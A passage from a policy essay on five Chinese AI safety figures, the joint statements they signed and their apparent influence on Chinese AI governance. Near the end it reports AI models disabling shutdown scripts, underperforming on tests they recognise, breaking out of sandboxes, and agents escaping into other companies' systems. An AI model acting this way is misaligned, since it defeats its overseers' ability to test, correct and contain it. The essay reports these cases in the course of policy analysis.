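All three are reasonable, but none of them supports "never". One example is a car that brakes by itself when a child runs into the road. Nobody has proved the system safe, but the driver has no time to decide, and a regulator can check whether cars with the system hit fewer people. If they do, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths. The maker can still be responsible for faults, and can limit faults shared across cars by introducing updates gradually. A nuclear launch is different because nobody can safely collect a record of successes and failures, and a single error could kill millions.

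So Zeng's rule is sound for decisions that are rare, grave and impossible to undo, but too strict for many others. The impossibility of proof adds little to the case for it. Keeping a person in charge is no guarantee either, because someone who has to approve hundreds of recommendations an hour can hardly consider each one. Zeng recognised this problem in 2023, when he warned that people supervising weapons could suffer from cognitive overload.

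Like Zeng, Yao starts from a lack of guarantees, though not exactly the same one, and he responds with better tests. His approach suits the braking system because evidence can accumulate there, but Zeng's is a better fit for the missile.

### Who signed what

The table covers nine joint texts. "Not listed" means the person is not among the main signatories or authors, and "unclear" means there is no firm evidence either way.

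| | Yao | Zhang | Zeng | Xue | Fu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Not listed | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Co-author | Co-author | Not listed | Co-author | Not listed |
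| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Signed | Signed | Unclear | Attended | Signed |
| Red-lines call, September 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Signed | Signed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Signed | Signed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

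Zhang, who has no documented tie to CnAISDA, is the only one of the five whose name is on all nine documents. Yao's is missing only from the first. Fu's is on three IDAIS statements but on none of the open calls with clear lists of signatories. This probably reflects a former diplomat's caution about public petitions more than any objection to red lines, since she endorsed them in Beijing and Venice.

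According to International Dialogues on AI Safety, the signatories in Beijing also included AI developers from two Chinese companies, the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance.

### What the texts ask for

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in 2023, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but does not propose specific measures.

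The 2024 Beijing statement was the first to set out specific red lines. It would prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

The Venice meeting added recommended procedures, which Gardels reprints in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In outline, a company training a new model would register it and test it for dangerous abilities. If the results stayed below the early-warning thresholds, limited testing would be enough. If they exceeded the thresholds, the company would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system's design makes serious harm unlikely. Governments could require independent experts to approve the case before the company trains the model further or releases it. Monitoring would continue after release, with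 automatic checks that could shut the model down if someone used it outside the conditions it was designed for.

An international body would make sure countries adopted minimum rules, and could eventually make market access depend on compliance. Countries would also work towards recognising each other's safety frameworks, an idea Xue Lan has since made central to his own proposals.

The plan's main strength is that it shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Its weakness is open-weight models, which the developer can't monitor or shut down after release. Fu signed the Venice statement five months before she defended open models against Bengio in Paris, and the two positions are consistent only if dangerous models stay closed.

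The statement also calls for independent global funds for safety and verification research to grow eventually to a third of spending on AI research and development. The *Science* paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, instead calls for large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their own AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Either proposal would require an enormous increase in funding. Neither includes a way to make anyone pay or a rule for what counts as safety research, and a company could meet the paper's target partly by relabelling work it already does.

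At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the signatories described deception as something already observed, no longer as a forecast. They wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. They asked for safety checks before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design.

Two open calls followed that autumn. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. It leaves negotiators to decide what the red lines should be, though the organisers' examples include AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that pose as people, both of which Zeng had raised at the Security Council. With less than four weeks left, governments look certain to miss the deadline.

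The other call, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, demands a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Yao and Zhang both signed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The statement leaves room for useful tools that fall short of superintelligence, so Yao can support the ban and still want AI in every laboratory. But it gives no way to recognise when a tool has become superintelligent. The ban would never end if scientists adopted Zeng's standard and waited for a mathematical proof.

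The London statement of April 2026 is narrower and more urgent. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), it warns that people with minimal technical skill and no state backing will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse will follow soon after. The signatories want governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and improve how they evaluate them. The statement includes loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, among the broader challenges for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

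The change of emphasis makes political sense, because rival governments can agree more easily about criminals and terrorists than about machines that escape control. It also gives the group its most testable prediction so far, since it should be clear by the spring of 2027 whether amateurs have begun to carry out attacks that once only states could.

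## How far their views have reached Chinese policy

Much of what the five figures have called for now appears in official Chinese documents, including a speech by Xi Jinping. It is much harder to show that the five influenced these documents. Officials may have taken their advice, but they may also have reached similar views for their own reasons or happened to act at about the same time.

### Ways into government

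Xue Lan has the clearest route into policy. He chaired the science ministry committee that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Zeng Yi also sits on that committee. Singer and colleagues regard the norms as the first significant appearance of concern about catastrophic AI risk in Chinese policy. But regulators' immediate priority was the content AI systems showed the public, which was the main subject of their 2021 to 2023 rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Xue's advice to the State Council may matter more than the norms, but it is not public.

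Andrew Yao's best-known link to the leadership is a letter from Xi dated 11 June 2024. Yao had first written to Xi about his two decades of teaching and research at Tsinghua, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2024). In his reply, which Northwest A&F University reposted in full in Chinese, Xi praised this work and asked Yao to keep training talent at home and help China become self-reliant in science and technology. Xi did not mention AI safety, so the letter is evidence of Yao's standing but not of any influence on safety policy. Yao had already signed two joint warnings about extreme risks by then, and evidently had not lost Xi's favour by doing so. He gave his warning about humanity being eliminated less than a month after the letter.

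Tsinghua itself gives its academics a way to reach policymakers. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as a main source of policy ideas, often as advisers to senior party leaders. They add that university presidents are generally party officials, who keep research in line with national goals. Ideas therefore pass in both directions, and when a professor and a minister use the same phrase, it could have come from either. For example, the association's Paris initiative calls for action against terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminals who use AI. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative had named the same three groups in October 2023, so the experts probably borrowed from the state.

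### What they asked for and what followed

| Official step | Closest request or contribution from the five | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Xue chaired the committee | Influence |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Early warning of catastrophic risks | Little more than coincidence in time |
| Safety framework 2.0, September 2025 | Red lines on self-copying and power-seeking | Agreement, perhaps some influence |
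| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Human control over AI | Agreement, perhaps distant influence |
| Founding of WAICO, July 2026 | Help for countries with less AI capacity | Agreement |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Regular contact about AI risks | Agreement |

The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, ten weeks after CnAISDA's launch in Paris. It was the Politburo's second on the subject, after one in 2018, according to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought this might reflect the influence of the CnAISDA group.

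There is little evidence for that. An outside expert leads each session, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University led this one, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The party had also called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, before CnAISDA existed. The call appeared in a passage on public safety that also covered pandemics and cybersecurity, where monitoring and emergency response are ordinary tools. Private advice from Tsinghua could still have played a part.

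### From scenario to guidance

The AI Safety Governance Framework matches their views more closely. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued it every September since 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces how the text developed. The first version raised the possibility of future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. Version 2.0, in 2025, added a sudden leap in intelligence to these possibilities and introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

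Self-copying and power-seeking were among the red lines that all five figures had endorsed in Beijing in March 2024, six months before the framework's first version. The drafters may have taken the ideas from the red lines, but both were already common in international work on AI risk. The framework's scenario also only describes what might happen, and does not prohibit it as a red line would.

The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes further. Its preface describes a trend towards AI that improves itself at an accelerating pace, and says that the question of whether this could outrun human control needs "attention and vigilance". It also calls for work on agreed guidelines for catastrophic risks. One box lists behaviour reported by the industry:

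- Models have disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task.
- Models have performed worse on purpose after recognising a test.
- Models have broken out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores.

Yao had predicted in 2025 that intelligent models would deceive people, and this list seems to confirm this. But the list also suggests that officials may simply have toughened their language in response to events. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a British testing sandbox, according to The Straits Times. The scientists may have prepared officials to take such incidents seriously, but the incidents would have been alarming anyway.

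The framework accepts both sides of Fu Ying's argument with Yoshua Bengio over open models. It criticises closed models for the reason Fu gave, that outsiders can hardly audit them. It also acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy, a difficulty her argument left out.

No public evidence connects any of the five to the drafting of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two contributors, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the internet regulator. Neither belongs to CnAISDA, but the unnamed research institutes and companies that also took part could include members.

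The framework is also only guidance. In a broadcast interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies. That gives developers a reason to follow it, but they do not have to meet its terms before releasing a model.

The regulator's May 2026 joint guidelines on AI agents are more specific. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Zeng has long argued for this kind of human control, though others have too.

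### Xi's speech and WAICO

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The 2021 norms use identical wording in English. This is the best evidence that an idea from Xue's committee reached Xi, though indirectly. The government's October 2023 initiative had also used the phrase, and Xi's speechwriters could easily have taken it from there.

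Xi also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as the Politburo summary had. The passage on safety contains no red lines or thresholds, and it comes second, after one on openness and innovation. Xi then objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Fu's complaint about geopolitical interference is similar, but she spent her career in the foreign ministry and may simply share its view.

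The conference's official conclusions come a little closer to what the experts wanted. In its 15-point chair's statement, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) asked leading companies to develop AI prudently and put guardrails on large models. It also encouraged countries to recognise each other's standards, partly to reduce the cost of cooperation. Xue wants them to recognise each other's safety tests, which is more demanding. The statement supports the United Nations' dialogue and scientific panel on AI but does not mention safety institutes, which had an important role in the Paris initiative.

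WAICO is the largest new institution of the period. Premier Li Qiang announced government support for such a body in July 2025, and it was founded a year later with 29 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xi called it an answer to the Global South. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres with six regional and multilateral groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

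These promises fit the sixth point of the Paris initiative, on help for countries with less capacity, and Yao's suggestion at the launch that such countries send students abroad. None of the promises concerns the dangers of frontier AI. There is no sign that any of the five proposed WAICO, and Xue's plan for it to begin with safety tests came after its founding. Whether WAICO follows that plan will be a better measure of his influence than the organisation's existence.

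### Official talks with the United States

The official talks have moved towards what Fu has wanted since 2019. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported in July that the governments had announced few details. He also described rising concern in both countries after Anthropic released Mythos in April.

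That concern was partly the two countries' worry about each other. On 13 September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as possible threats to the country's critical infrastructure. Fear of American cyberattacks gives Beijing a reason to talk that doesn't depend on warnings about superintelligence.

Later that month, Xi's visit to the United States produced a "channel" for reporting AI incidents. Two researchers at Fu's centre had called for something similar, but China Daily published their remarks on 24 September, as Xi was arriving, probably too late to shape the agreement. Xue's call for a notification system appeared in October, after the announcement. In July he had expected little more from Washington, so his position seems to have followed the policy in this case. The unofficial dialogue that Fu's centre runs with Brookings may have helped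 make the agreement possible over the years, but no public account traces the channel to it.

The channel may be of little use in a crisis. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, recalls that China declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute. She also objects that such a channel only works after something has gone wrong, and would rather see companies and researchers exchange information directly. CnAISDA could in principle help with those exchanges.

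On 23 October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Voice of America (November 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Zeng had asked the Security Council for much the same in 2023. No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement Bessent described.

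### What CnAISDA has done

CnAISDA's own record consists mostly of meetings. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it hosted panels on subjects such as the risks of AI agents and technical ways to verify international agreements. According to AI Frontiers, many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time.

The association also lent its name to a new version of voluntary commitments that seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed in December 2024 through an industry alliance. The new version put slightly more weight on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not sign it. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories to a similar international pledge, made at the 2024 Seoul summit, had fulfilled it by October 2025.

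The workshop in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 is the best evidence of what the association does now. Science and technology officials from foreign embassies were among the more than 70 participants. Three talks followed Yao's opening remarks, and they dealt with different things that one might measure:

- Xue spoke on assessing national AI capabilities, which concerns what a country can do with AI.
- Xu Wei spoke on safety benchmarks, which are sets of tests for a model.
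- Xu Jia of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". Models of this kind usually grade how well an organisation manages something, from improvised measures to systematic ones.

A country or company needs more than one of these measures, because a developer with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous model, and a company whose model passes its tests could still handle an emergency badly. The summary by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University does not give the maturity model's levels or any results.

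Participants also discussed mutual recognition of standards and the role safety institutes should play. The summary lists no agreed standard, joint test or other decision. The workshop shows that CnAISDA can bring foreign officials and Chinese evaluators together, which is useful when the two governments are just starting to talk. The workshop's theme, frontier AI and critical infrastructure, also appeared in the chair's statement published the day before, so the association may have been following the official agenda as much as shaping it.

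### New language, few obligations

Sceptics can point to CnAISDA's lack of visible staff or money, and to the apparent motive for its government support. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs it, but Singer and colleagues think the government mainly wants to take part in global discussions. When the party called for a safety supervision system in 2024, many observers expected an institute that would test models domestically. AI Frontiers concluded that China had instead created "more of an engagement platform".

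American restrictions make even that job harder. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist in March 2025. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expected it to discourage exchanges because it is unclear what the listing permits on a technical subject like AI.

China's leaders still put development first. Framework 3.0 calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same paragraph that mentions catastrophic risks. Thorbecke reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks" themselves.

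The opposing case rests on how much official language has changed. In 2023, Chinese rules on generative AI mainly concerned politically sensitive content. By September 2026, a document issued under the internet regulator's guidance discussed self-improving AI and models that deceive their testers. The Straits Times concludes that Chinese authorities consider the escape of advanced AI from human oversight serious enough to plan for.

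The sceptics have been right about obligations, though. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Zeng, by contrast, thinks nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin support a ban on developing it. The five have probably helped to make loss of control a respectable subject in Beijing, but there is little evidence that they have persuaded the government to restrain Chinese AI developers.

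In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. If a future law requires companies to test for loss of control and hold back models that fail, the experts will have a much stronger claim to have changed policy.
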